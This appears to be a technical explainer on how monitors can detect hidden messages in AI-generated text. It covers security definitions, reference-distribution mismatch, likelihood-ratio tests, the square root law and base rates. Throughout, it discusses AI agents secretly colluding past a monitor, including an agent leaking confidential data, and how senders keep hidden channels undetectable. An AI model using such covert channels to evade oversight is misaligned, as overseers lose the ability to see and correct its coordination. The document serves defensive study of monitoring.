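# Detecting hidden messages in AI-generated text when the monitor's reference distribution differs from the sender's

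## What perfect security promises, and against which distribution

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that an onlooker does not notice it. Encryption, by contrast, makes a message unreadable but leaves the scrambled text in plain view. Researchers call text that carries no hidden message *covertext* and text that carries one *stegotext*. Steganalysis is the practice of determining whether an object contains a hidden message. Until recently, most of this work concerned photographs and audio files. Language models made prose a practical carrier too, because they write by making a long series of random choices, and whoever controls those choices can use them to encode information.

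The standard illustration is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1983. As Böhme retells it in *Advanced Statistical Steganalysis* (2010), two prisoners want to plan an escape, and a warden reads everything they send each other. If the warden learns of a plan, or sees scrambled writing that might conceal one, both prisoners go into solitary confinement. Encryption alone therefore can't protect them, and they need letters that won't make the warden suspicious. This reference calls the warden the monitor, who reads the letters but doesn't change them. A warden who also rewrites the letters to destroy any hidden messages faces a different problem.

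AI oversight can produce the same situation. A developer has one model carry out tasks and a second model evaluate the results, and a monitor reads the reports and verdicts they exchange. If the acting model could hide a request to approve faulty work in its reports, the log would still look normal. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) calls the general case secret collusion and shows why it could arise without any intent to deceive. Suppose an agent's objective combines a primary goal, such as the value of an investment portfolio, with a penalty for forbidden coordination. If coordination helps with the goal and the penalty applies only when somebody notices, optimisation favours hidden coordination because it scores higher than honest work, even though honest work can still score higher than open coordination.

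### Sampling, and where a message can hide

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unwanted" might consist of "un", "want" and "ed". At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the tokens so far. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text, so a model with a given prompt and settings assigns a probability to every text it could write.

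The settings matter as much as the weights here. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, and truncation removes unlikely tokens. The *sampling configuration* is everything besides the weights that shapes the probabilities, including the prompt and the hardware.

A message can be hidden in the random draw that picks each token. Ordinarily a random number generator supplies the number that decides between "noon" and "nine". Distribution-preserving steganography replaces that number with bits that depend on a secret key and an encrypted message. To anyone without the key, these bits look random, so each token still comes up as often as the model's probabilities dictate. A receiver with the same model, context and key can recover the bits. The model's weights don't change, and Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, describe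 their scheme as a direct replacement for the ordinary sampling module.

The sender in most of this literature is therefore a program that runs a model and controls its sampling. A model that writes text in the usual way has no access to its own random number generator. A capable enough model might manage something similar unaided, but Motwani and colleagues found this ability limited in the models they tested.

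### Three distributions

Three sets of probabilities are in play, and much confusion about detection comes from treating two of them as one.

The *honest distribution*, H, gives the probabilities of the texts that the deployed system produces when nobody is hiding a message. The *sender distribution*, S, gives the probabilities of the texts that the sender produces when hiding a message. The *reference distribution*, Q, is whatever the monitor uses as its standard of normal text, such as the deployed model, another model, or a statistical summary of past logs.

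Suppose an assistant has written "The review meeting starts at" and only four tokens can come next. The numbers below are invented.

| Next token | H | S, crude scheme | S, perfectly secure scheme | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| nine | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| ten | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| dawn | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The crude scheme uses all four tokens equally often, so it produces "dawn" far more often than H does. Given enough text, a monitor that knows H can detect this by counting tokens. Counting can't detect the perfectly secure scheme, because it produces each token with the same probability as H.

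Now suppose a monitor has only Q. Under Q, "noon" should appear 40 per cent of the time, but it appears 50 per cent of the time. This excess is equally present in honest text and perfectly secure stegotext, because it measures how far the monitor's model is from the deployed one. An alarm based on it would flag both kinds of text at the same rate.

### Two definitions of security

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a work he first presented in 1998, treated the warden's task as a statistical hypothesis test: given a text, decide whether it came from the covertext distribution or the stegotext distribution. He measured the security of a scheme by the relative entropy between them, also known as the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. With H as the covertext distribution it reads

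$$D(H\|S)=\sum_x H(x)\,\log\frac{H(x)}{S(x)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. In words, take a text from the honest system, ask how much more probable it is under H than under S, take the logarithm, and average over honest texts. For the single step in the table, with logarithms to base 2, the crude scheme comes out at about 0.26 bits and the perfectly secure scheme at exactly zero. Cachin calls a scheme ε-secure if the divergence stays below some small number ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

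Zero divergence means that S and H are the same distribution. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2008) states this as a condition on texts of every length and on every set of texts: the chance that a text falls in the set is the same with a hidden message as without. Any test a monitor could run, whether a word count, a trained classifier or a careful human reader, sorts texts into those it flags and those it passes. The flagged texts form a set, so stegotext is as likely to be in it as covertext. The detection rate therefore equals the false-alarm rate for every possible test.

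A text can carry a message without showing any statistical trace of it. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) includes a theorem that an encoding procedure is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, which is a joint distribution of two variables that leaves the distribution of each unchanged. Here the variables are the message and the text. They depend on each other, and someone with the key can exploit that dependence. The monitor sees only the text, which has the same distribution as it would without a hidden message.

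Hopper, Langford and von Ahn gave a computational version in 2002, which Qi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography*, set beside Cachin's. It takes the form of a game. An adversary gets access to a box that is either the encoder, working with a secret key, or an honest sampler that draws from the channel distribution. The adversary may choose the messages to hide, look at the texts that come out, and must say which box it has. Its advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

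$$\left|\Pr[\text{says "encoder"} \mid \text{encoder}]-\Pr[\text{says "encoder"} \mid \text{honest sampler}]\right|$$

The scheme is secure if this advantage is negligible for every adversary that runs in polynomial time. An advantage is negligible if, as the key gets longer, it eventually falls below one over any fixed power of the key length.

Unlike the computational definition, Cachin's information-theoretic one holds against a monitor with unlimited computing power. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short key into a long run of bits, so it can produce only as many different runs as there are keys, and a monitor with unlimited computing power could try them all. Motwani and colleagues therefore list a shared one-time pad, a random key used only once, as a requirement for information-theoretic security, while a shared pseudorandom generator or public keys are enough for computational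 security. The difference hardly matters for a real monitor, because nobody expects to catch a hidden message by breaking a sound cryptographic generator.

Researchers who build these algorithms disagree about whether some published schemes labeled "provably secure" meet either definition. Qi and colleagues count Meteor, a 2021 scheme, among those that leave the model's probabilities untouched, but Yan and Murawaki (2026) write in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* that Meteor inevitably distorts them. A monitor should read a claim of provable security as a claim about one algorithm under stated assumptions.

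### Whose text counts as covertext

Both definitions compare stegotext with covertext, but neither specifies what covertext is. When researchers apply them to language models, they use the model's own output as covertext, not human writing or the output of whatever model a monitor has. Pang and Bai obtain the covertext distribution from a language model, and their security game compares the encoder with that model's own sampler. Qi and colleagues describe the goal as embedding that an observer cannot tell apart from the normal generation process, "i.e., random sampling". They reject earlier fixes for a decoding problem because those fixes removed candidate tokens, so the output no longer followed the model's probabilities.

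The monitor in these games knows more than most real monitors. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, security should rest on the key alone, and the attacker may know everything else. Pang and Bai follow this convention: their warden knows the scheme, the language model and the tokenizer. Beneš and Böhme (2024), in *Kerckhoffs in Prison*, point out that the principle causes trouble for photographs, because a warden who knew everything but the key would have the original picture and could compare the two. Generated text has no original, so a warden who holds the weights and all the parameters must still tell which of two sources of pseudorandomness produced the text. They also note that Cachin assumed all parties know the probability distributions.

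This makes the guarantee very strong in one respect. If S equals H, even a monitor with full knowledge of H can do no better than chance. Using a different reference model Q does not help, because any test built on Q will flag texts from S and H at the same rate.

In another respect the guarantee is narrow. Yan and Murawaki make the limit visible with an inequality. They distinguish the true language model of the monitored channel, which can stand for H here, from the model M that the sender runs, and both of these from M with a steganographic algorithm built in, which is S. Writing d for total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, they have

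$$d(H,S)\;\le\;d(H,M)+d(M,S)$$

A security proof deals with the last term. A perfectly secure scheme makes that term zero, so S equals M, but leaves d(H, M) unchanged. Yan and Murawaki set d(H, M) aside on the grounds that it depends on progress in language modelling in general. That is a sensible division of labour for someone designing an encoding algorithm, but it leaves out the part that a monitor may be able to detect.

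Suppose the honest assistant follows H, and the sender runs a perfectly secure scheme on a slightly different model, whose probabilities are in the table's column for Q. The scheme's proof is valid, and S matches the sender's model exactly. But S differs from H by 0.10 in total variation, because "noon" comes up 40 per cent of the time instead of the 50 per cent it would under H. A monitor that knows H could detect this difference. However, the difference comes from the change of model, and an innocent change to the same model would also produce it.

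How likely such a gap is in practice depends on who the sender is. If the sender is the deployed system itself, with its ordinary prompt and settings and only its random numbers replaced, then M equals H and there is no gap. In any other arrangement, the equality has to be shown. Qi and colleagues say the sender and receiver must agree on the model with its tokenizer, the pseudorandom generator, the keys and the context of each text, and Motwani and colleagues add the sampling temperature. But this agreement doesn't ensure that the two conspirators match the honest system, since they can share a temperature that the deployed assistant never uses.

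### Artificial and empirical covers

All of this assumes that H is known. Böhme distinguishes two kinds of cover by whether that assumption holds. *Artificial* covers are sequences drawn from a defined distribution. There is no uncertainty about its parameters or about whether it is the right model, because the process that generates the symbols is the model. *Empirical* covers, such as photographs, are records of the world, and nobody knows their distribution. We can estimate it from samples, but the full set of dependencies between the parts of a picture remains unknown, and a single picture is not enough to infer it.

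Human writing is in the same category as photographs. Ryabko and Ryabko remark that no known simple model describes natural-language texts well. They also prove that some sources are so complicated that any scheme which hides a fixed share of bits per symbol without changing the statistics must be exponentially complex. They think natural language is probably such a source, but they do not prove it.

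In 2010 Böhme saw little practical use for artificial covers. He argued that if the parties know the distribution of a simple channel exactly, they can convert its symbols to random bits and back, and anywhere that allows random-looking bits will also allow ordinary encrypted messages. He also doubted that people could exchange computer-generated material without attracting notice. The only working example he knew of was a low-bandwidth channel in the animated backgrounds of video calls. Language models have made that doubt much weaker. Qi and colleagues observe that generative models supply explicit probabilities and reproducible sampling, and that generated material is now common enough to provide cover. Observers expect all text between two AI agents to be generated.

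Böhme gave a warning about generated covers that still holds. A sender who passes them off as records of reality is back in the empirical case, because the monitor can exploit every way in which the generator falls short of the real thing. For example, any test that recognises machine prose can flag a letter supposedly written by a person, even if the message hidden in it is perfectly secure. The test detects only that a machine wrote the letter, not whether it contains a hidden message, so it is useless in a channel where both parties are openly machines.

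Whether a language model's output is artificial or empirical depends on what the observer has. A party with the weights, the complete prompt and the sampling configuration can calculate the probability of each token. A monitor that has only the text must estimate the distribution, much as it would for photographs from an unknown camera. In image analysis, the problem of estimating it from the wrong material is called cover-source mismatch. Beneš and Böhme describe how detectors trained on one source of covers perform worse on another. They use this example to argue that experiments should not always grant the attacker full knowledge, since the attacker seldom has it outside the laboratory.

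*An Epistemological Approach to Steganography* (Böhme, 2009) argues that the prisoners' problem has an empirical dimension that no definition can remove without substantially simplifying the problem. The definitions of perfect security for language models remove it by treating the sender's model as the standard for normal text. This is mathematically legitimate, but it makes perfect security a relation between two distributions, which nobody can certify by examining a text alone.

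### What a sharp belief about normal text can do

Motwani and colleagues apply these ideas to the monitored agents. In their account of the information-theoretic setting, innocuous communication follows a covertext distribution that all parties know. A monitor that only reads may treat a text as suspicious if it has little or no support under that distribution, meaning the honest system would hardly ever write it. The accuracy of this detection is therefore limited by the accuracy of the monitor's belief about what is normal.

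The table shows that detection depends on how precisely the monitor knows the honest distribution. A monitor that knows "noon" should come up half the time can expose the crude scheme, which produces it a quarter of the time. A monitor that knows only that the figure lies between 0.2 and 0.6 cannot, because honest text and stegotext both fall inside that range, and more text will not help until its estimate improves. Judging texts one at a time would also miss the crude scheme. A meeting at dawn has a probability of 0.10 in honest text, so no single instance is suspicious, and only the frequency reveals the scheme. A test for text that is unlikely under the honest distribution catches clumsy methods, such as code words the honest system would not use, but can miss a scheme that only shifts the odds among ordinary words.

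A sharper monitor does no better against a perfectly secure scheme. Motwani and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that leaks confidential investment information to a user. The leak is statistically detectable if the agent uses an improvised code, but not if it uses a perfectly secure scheme with a shared one-time pad. They conclude that monitoring communications cannot overcome the problem by itself. This conclusion follows from the definition of perfect security, and so depends on the same condition, that S equals H for the system as deployed.

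Their framework includes both a monitor that can only read the channel and one that can also inspect each agent's internal state and rerun its computation. The second monitor might find a stored key, or a sampler that takes its numbers from somewhere other than the usual generator. When S equals H, the text contains no evidence of a hidden message, so any evidence has to come from this kind of inspection or from what the two models do afterward.

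## Working out whether any test can succeed, and how much text it needs

Any test can be written as a function φ that gives each text x a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the monitor flags it. A yes-or-no rule uses only 0 and 1, and values in between allow for a monitor that tosses a coin in doubtful cases. The function may depend on the reference distribution Q. The monitor flags honest text at the rate ΣH(x)φ(x) and stegotext at the rate ΣS(x)φ(x). The difference between the two rates is

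$$\sum_x \bigl(S(x)-H(x)\bigr)\,\varphi(x)$$

If S equals H, every term is zero for any φ, and therefore for any Q. This also holds when x is a whole archive of texts, so collecting more texts doesn't help, provided that S and H are equal for archives as well as single texts.

The sum is largest when φ is 1 for every text that is more likely under S than under H, and 0 for the rest. It then equals the total variation (TV) between S and H, so the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate can't exceed the TV. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) expresses the same limit as accuracy. If half the texts carry a message, the best possible monitor judges a share (1 + TV)/2 of them correctly. In the earlier example of a meeting time, the crude scheme that uses all four tokens equally often has a TV of 0.25, so the best possible monitor judges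 a single announcement correctly 62.5% of the time.

*Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026) proves that hiding a payload in a text while keeping its meaning must raise the text's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, by about the complexity of the payload. This does not show that a perfectly secure sender can be detected, because the theorem compares one covertext with its rewritten version. An honest model that rewrites the same covertext also makes random choices, which raise the complexity too. A perfectly secure sender replaces that randomness with the payload, so its text is typically no more complex than honest samples.

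Shportko also tested one scheme using a perplexity score (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model) and reports a paired t-statistic of 5.11 over 300 samples. If that means 300 pairs, the average shift is only about 0.3 standard deviations of the paired differences. A shift that small would be of little help in judging a single text, and a monitor rarely has the paired text for comparison. A detectable shift is compatible with the proof, because it would mean that S differs from H for that scheme.

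### The four cases

Suppose a monitor collects 400 independent meeting announcements and counts how many say "noon". It raises an alarm if the count is so far from its expectation, in either direction, that Q would produce such a count in only 1% of batches. The honest system writes "noon" half the time. The wrong reference, as before, puts the figure at 40%. A normal approximation gives these alarm rates:

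| Sender | Reference | Honest batches flagged | Stegotext batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = H | Q = H | 1% | 1% |
| S = H | Q ≠ H | 93% | 93% |
| S ≠ H (crude scheme) | Q = H | 1% | nearly 100% |
| S ≠ H (crude scheme) | Q ≠ H | 93% | nearly 100% |
| S ≠ H (sender's model is Q) | Q ≠ H | 93% | 1% |

If the sender is perfectly secure and the monitor's reference is correct, the sender's text follows the reference distribution, so the monitor flags it no more often than its chosen false-alarm rate.

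With the same sender and a wrong reference, the monitor finds a statistically strong anomaly in nearly every batch. Someone who looked only at the suspicious channel could easily mistake this for proof of a hidden message. Larger samples make the problem worse, and with 4,000 announcements per batch, the monitor would flag practically all honest text.

If S differs from H and the reference is correct, the anomaly is informative, because honest text rarely shows it.

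When both S and Q differ from H, the result depends on how they differ. The monitor flags almost all text from the crude scheme, but it also flags almost all honest text. In the last row, the sender runs a perfectly secure scheme on the same model that the monitor uses as its reference, which could happen if both picked the same popular open model. The monitor then passes 99% of the stegotext and flags 93% of the honest text.

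A monitor that has text it knows to be honest can correct much of this by moving the thresholds until they flag 1% of honest batches. This changes the results in the fourth row to those in the third, but in the second row it only lowers both rates to 1%. Some tests also tolerate a wrong reference in other ways.

### What the equality has to cover

The claim that S equals H covers everything the monitor observes, and real senders can make it false in ways that a proof about single tokens doesn't address.

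The hidden bits are usually pseudorandom, so the equality holds only in the computational sense, but that is enough to protect the text. If an efficient test could tell stegotext from covertext, someone could find out whether an unknown run of bits was pseudorandom by driving the sampler with those bits and testing the resulting text. The test would therefore break the generator. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, shows that secure steganography requires both one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and the ability to sample from the channel.

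Running a suspected decoder on the text doesn't get around this. Ryabko and Ryabko built a scheme with no secret key, so a monitor can extract the hidden bits, but it can't tell whether they are an encrypted message or noise, because text with no hidden message also decodes to random-looking bits.

Key reuse is a more practical weakness, because each text can follow H exactly while the texts together don't. A sender that uses the same random bits twice with the same prompt writes the same text twice. Two honest announcements choose the same meeting time with probability 0.345, so they would agree on twenty such choices less than once in a billion times. A monitor can find such repeats without a model, but it must rule out innocent causes such as a cache or a fixed random seed. *STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026) attributes the lack of provable security in an early arithmetic-coding scheme to randomness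 reused across tokens, and its own scheme derives a new key for each message.

Length matters because if a sender stops writing when its message ends, the length of the text depends on the message. Ryabko and Ryabko's sender avoids this by filling the rest of the last block with random noise, and Fleshman has the model sample the end of a text like any other token. But Fleshman's sender still posts more comments when a message needs more space, so the number of comments could be statistically unusual even if each comment is statistically perfect.

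A monitor that logs response times might notice some schemes without examining the text, because they draw candidates from a sampler repeatedly until one encodes the right bits. *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling* (Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich, 2006) cites a result by Dedić and colleagues that hiding w bits per unit of text this way takes 2^w draws, so ten bits take about a thousand. Schemes that work directly from the model's probabilities don't need these repeated draws.

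### The best test

Suppose now that S does differ from H and the monitor knows both. The likelihood-ratio test adds up, token by token, how much more probable the text is under S than under H:

$$\Lambda(x)=\log\frac{S(x)}{H(x)}=\sum_t\log\frac{S(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{H(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

Here x_t is the token at position t and x_{<t} is everything before it. The monitor chooses a threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate and flags the text if Λ exceeds it. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a lower miss rate.

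Under the crude scheme, using base-2 logarithms, each "noon" subtracts 1 bit from the total, "nine" adds nothing, "ten" adds 0.74 and "dawn" adds 1.32. The average per announcement is −0.26 bits in honest text and +0.26 in stegotext. A single announcement is not enough to tell the two apart, but after 40 the expected totals are about −10 bits for honest text and +10 for stegotext.

These two averages are KL divergences. On honest text, Λ falls by D(H||S) per step, and on stegotext it rises by D(S||H). If the monitor has to put Q in the place of H, the average on honest text changes to

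$$D(H\|Q)-D(H\|S)$$

This is negative, as it should be, only if Q is closer to H than S is. The crude scheme meets this condition, since D(H||Q) is 0.03 bits and D(H||S) is 0.26 bits. Even the wrong reference therefore works when the monitor knows which scheme to look for. A subtler sender's distribution may be closer to H than Q is. The test score for honest text then drifts toward the alarm threshold, and a false alarm becomes more likely as the monitor reads more of that text.

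### Cachin's bound and Stein's lemma

The divergence also limits what any test can achieve. A test reduces a whole text to one of two outcomes, flag or pass, and discarding information in this way can't increase the divergence between two distributions. Write α for the false-alarm rate and β for the miss rate. Under H the outcomes have probabilities α and 1 − α, and under S they have 1 − β and β. Comparing the two pairs gives the bound that Cachin drew from his definition of security:

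$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\;\le\;D(H\|S)$$

If the monitor tolerates no false alarms, α is zero and the left side becomes log(1/β), so the miss rate is at least 2^−D. When D is 0.1 bit, this minimum is 2^−0.1, or about 93%. Allowing 1% false alarms helps very little, since solving the inequality numerically still gives a miss rate of at least 90%.

D in this bound is the total divergence of all the messages the monitor examines together, so a sender who is safe sending one message may not be safe sending many. If a single message has a divergence of 0.1 bit, 100 independent messages have 10 bits, and the guaranteed miss rate for a monitor that judges them as one batch drops to about 0.1%.

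Cachin's bound sets a lower limit on the miss rate, and Stein's lemma shows that a good test comes close to it. For n independent observations and any fixed false-alarm rate, the lowest achievable miss rate shrinks roughly as 2^(−nD), where D is the divergence D(H||S) of one observation. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) gives the version that Moulin and colleagues worked out for steganography, in which the probability of a miss falls exponentially if the sender hides a fixed amount per unit of cover. If the miss rate is held fixed instead, the false-alarm rate falls exponentially, at a speed set by D(S||H).

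Tokens in a text aren't independent, so the lemma applies to them only approximately. But the divergence of a whole text is still the sum of the average divergences at each token, given the tokens before it.

### How much text a 1% difference needs

Differences between language models are often easier to measure as total variation than as divergence. Pinsker's inequality connects them. With natural logarithms, for which the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits), it reads

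$$D\;\ge\;2d^2$$

where d is the total variation. Take a sender whose token probabilities differ from the honest ones by 1% in total variation on average. Fleshman measured differences of 0.8 to 1.4% per token between two kinds of graphics processor running the same model, so this is a realistic size for a small discrepancy. Pinsker's inequality gives at least 2 × 0.01², or 0.0002 nats per token. If the gap varies from token to token, the average divergence can only be higher.

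Suppose the monitor reads n tokens and sets its threshold at nD, the average total for stegotext. About half of stegotexts fall below this threshold, so the monitor misses them. Honest text exceeds it with probability at most e^(−nD), because texts at least K times as probable under S as under H make up at most 1/K of honest text. This bound guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1% once nD reaches ln 100, or about 4.6. With D = 0.0002, that requires about 23,000 tokens.

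This figure is conservative. If Λ is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for a sum of many small terms, about 13,500 tokens are enough for the same two error rates. Lowering the miss rate to 10% takes about 32,500 tokens, and lowering it to 1% takes 54,000. Because Pinsker's inequality squares the difference, smaller differences require much more text. At 0.1% per token, the requirement rises from 23,000 tokens to 2.3 million.

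Pinsker's inequality also limits how well any monitor can detect hidden messages. *Anchored Sliding Window* (2026) combines it with the additivity of divergence to show that the total variation over a whole text is at most the square root of half the summed per-token divergences. If a sender's divergence is exactly 0.0002 nats per token, the total variation over 100 tokens is at most 0.1. Given equal numbers of texts with and without hidden messages, even a monitor with full knowledge is then right at most 55% of the time, so such a sender can safely send short messages.

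All of these figures hold only if the monitor knows both distributions with errors well below the 1% it is looking for. That condition is very hard to meet, and even then an honest system that moved to the sender's hardware could produce the same evidence.

Larger departures from the model can expose the sender within a few paragraphs. *Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that sorts tokens into groups of nearly equal probability and uses the message to choose the group. The security proof requires exactly equal groups, which a finite vocabulary seldom allows, and the abstract claims only "nearly perfect security". The measured divergence between model and stegotext was 0.03 to 0.05 per token, compared with about 2.5 for the crudest older method. By the calculation above, that is enough for a monitor who has the model and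 knows the scheme to detect the sender within 100 to 250 tokens, whichever logarithm base the paper used.

### The square root law

A sender that knows its scheme is imperfect can use it sparingly. Suppose it applies the crude scheme to only a small share of the meeting announcements, which it selects with a secret key, and writes the rest honestly. The monitor counts "dawn", which has a probability of 0.10 in honest text and 0.25 where a message is hidden.

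In 10,000 announcements, the count averages 1,000 when there is no hidden message, with a standard deviation of 30. If the sender hides data in 200 announcements, the expected count shifts by 30, which is one standard deviation. A test with a 1% false alarm rate would catch this about 9% of the time. In a million announcements the standard deviation is 300, so the sender can use 2,000 at the same risk of detection. With a hundred times as much text, the payload grows tenfold, from 400 to 4,000 bits at two bits per announcement.

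This is the square root law. In Ker's statement, a cover consists of n independent random bits and a payload of size m changes their statistics wherever it lands. If m grows faster than √n, the monitor can eventually build a detector as accurate as it likes. If m grows more slowly than √n, every detector eventually does little better than guessing. In his doctoral dissertation Filler derives the law from the divergence. If a share β of the positions carries payload, with symbol probabilities p in honest material and q in payload positions, then for small β

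$$D\;\approx\;n\beta^2\,\frac{(p-q)^2}{2p(1-p)}\ \text{nats}$$

To keep D constant as n grows, the sender must reduce β as 1/√n. The number of positions it uses, βn, then grows as √n. The sender can also encode information in the choice of positions, but this adds only a logarithmic factor.

This limit does not apply to a perfectly secure sender. Its D is zero at any length, so it can hide a fixed number of bits per token indefinitely. Ryabko and Ryabko show that for sources with limited memory, this number can approach the entropy of the source. In the meeting example, the entropy is 1.74 bits per announcement, so a perfectly secure sender could hide up to 17,400 bits in 10,000 announcements and 1.74 million bits in a million.

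The evidence for the law is good, but it comes from images and mathematical sources. Filler, Ker and Fridrich proved it in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) for sources in which each symbol depends on the one before. Ker, Pevný and colleagues tested it on real images with three working embedding methods in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008). In one of these tests, which Filler reproduces, the payload that left a detector's error rate unchanged grew as image size to the power 0.53, close to the predicted 0.5. Ker conjectured that the law holds more widely if distant parts of the cover are almost independent. It is unclear whether prose meets that condition, because a name on the first page of a story can reappear on the last.

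Filler's proof of the law assumes a monitor with perfect knowledge, but he points out that the law applies to the sender as soon as the monitor has any detector that does better than chance. The detector must still respond to the difference between S and H. If it responds only to the difference between Q and H, it won't improve with more text.

When a sender runs a perfectly secure scheme on a slightly wrong model, hiding fewer bits in the same amount of text is no safer. The 1% discrepancy affects every token the model writes, whether the text carries a thousand hidden bits or one. To be safer, the sender has to write less text with that model. If it uses the wrong model for one conversation in 100, and single conversations are too short to stand out, the average shift across the log is 100 times smaller. The monitor then needs about 10,000 times as much text, or 230 million tokens instead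 of 23,000. Ker calls this setting batch steganography and the monitor's response pooled steganalysis. In 2010 he listed good ways of pooling the evidence among the unsolved problems.

### Senders with an imperfect sampler

Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich studied how badly a small error in the sender's model can harm the sender's security. They took a scheme that is secure with a perfect sampler and replaced the sampler with one that produces the next unit, which could be a token or a tile of a picture, based on only the last α units.

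They proved that the scheme stays secure exactly when no efficient test can detect the effect of the forgetting. The scheme's output is indistinguishable from the forgetful sampler's, so a test that separates honest text from the sampler's imitation will work about as often on stegotext. Conversely, the sender's risk is at most the sum of the risk that someone breaks the encryption, a small term for bias in the encoding, and the detectability of one forgetful step multiplied by the number of steps. Because the last term grows with the number of steps, errors that are negligible in one step can add up over a long text.

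In one application they analyse, a sender takes several pictures of a motionless scene, cuts them into tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, and builds a composite by picking each tile from whichever picture encodes the right bit. Although every tile is genuine, the method is secure only if neighbouring tiles vary independently, since otherwise the composite breaks a correlation that real photographs have. Steganographers had overlooked such correlations before. For years they replaced the lowest bit of each pixel because those bits looked random, until Moskowitz, Longdon and Chang showed that they correlate with the highest bits.

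Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich then constructed a source in which a sender can be caught if its sampler's memory is even one step too short. Each unit consists of a random number and a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature covers the new number and the α numbers before it. A sampler with a memory of only α − 1 units lacks one of these numbers, so its signatures are invalid. The sender can otherwise only copy from honest texts it has stored, and it will run out of them. A monitor can catch the sender with near certainty by asking for one more text than the sender has stored and checking for invalid signatures and duplicates. The monitor doesn't need to use statistics or know the probabilities.

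The construction is artificial, and the authors call it pathological. It rests on a standard cryptographic assumption and uses signatures, which ordinary prose doesn't contain. Still, it shows that a sampler can be nearly correct without being nearly undetectable. Real text has weaker constraints of the same type. For example, an invoice must add up, and a reply should agree with what its writer claimed twenty messages earlier. A sender whose model has lost the start of the conversation could closely match the honest system's word frequencies and still contradict an earlier message. A single contradiction is weak evidence, however, because honest models also make these errors, and the monitor has to know how often they do.

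### Base rates

Nearly all of a test's alarms can be false even if the test does well on every measure discussed so far. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a hidden message, and a test catches 90% of these with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among a million conversations, 100 contain a hidden message, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 conversations without one. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct.

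For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. In the 1% example, with 90% detection, a monitor that knows both S and H would need only about twice as much text to reach that rate, or about 63,000 tokens instead of 32,500. Few conversations are that long, so the monitor would have to combine all the text from one agent or account. If Q is wrong, extra text may not lower the false-alarm rate.

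Another option is to test fresh text from the flagged conversations. A second test with the same error rates would leave 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so 45% would be correct. This works only if the errors of the two tests are independent. When the false alarms come from a gap between Q and H, an honest conversation that set off the first test is likely to set off the second for the same reason. If the sender is perfectly secure, the odds that a flagged conversation contains a hidden message remain one in 10,000.

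## Testing with the sender's own weights

A monitor that has the deployed model's weights can calculate the honest distribution instead of estimating it from old logs. Companies that oversee their own AI agents can do this, as can anyone who oversees a system built on openly published weights. If the monitor also knows the scheme, as the formal definitions of security assume, it can run the encoder with its own keys and produce as much labelled stegotext as it needs to train a detector.

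### Scoring a text token by token

The monitor starts by reconstructing the sampling configuration, which includes hidden system instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved documents, the markers that separate speakers, and the temperature and truncation settings. A missing line of the prompt changes the calculated probabilities for both honest text and stegotext.

The monitor also needs the sender's exact tokens. If the log stores only text, the monitor has to tokenize it again, and the same text can sometimes be split in more than one way. This is a minor problem if the monitor has the right tokenizer. In Fleshman's experiments, a reader from the sender's own model family recovered 99.9% of the token boundaries from the posted text.

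Next, the monitor runs the finished text through the model in a single pass. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the actual preceding tokens rather than its own guesses. This is much faster than generation. With models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Fleshman's receiver scores a posted message in 44 to 69 milliseconds, while writing the message took several seconds.

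The pass gives a full set of probabilities at every position, from which the monitor calculates four numbers. For the meeting announcement they look like this:

| Next token | Probability under H | Rank | Log-probability (bits) | Interval for the PIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 0.50 | 1 | −1.00 | 0 to 0.50 |
| nine | 0.25 | 2 | −2.00 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| ten | 0.15 | 3 | −2.74 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
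| dawn | 0.10 | 4 | −3.32 | 0.90 to 1 |

Suppose the text has "ten". Its log-probability is −2.74 bits and its rank is 3. The entropy, which is the average surprise under the model at this position, is 1.74 bits whichever token appears. The surprise of "ten" is 2.74 bits, about one bit above that average. In honest text these differences average out to zero over many tokens, however predictable the subject is. The crude scheme averages 0.52 bits above the entropy per announcement. After 40 announcements the expected excess is 21 bits, while the total for honest text has a standard deviation of about 5 bits.

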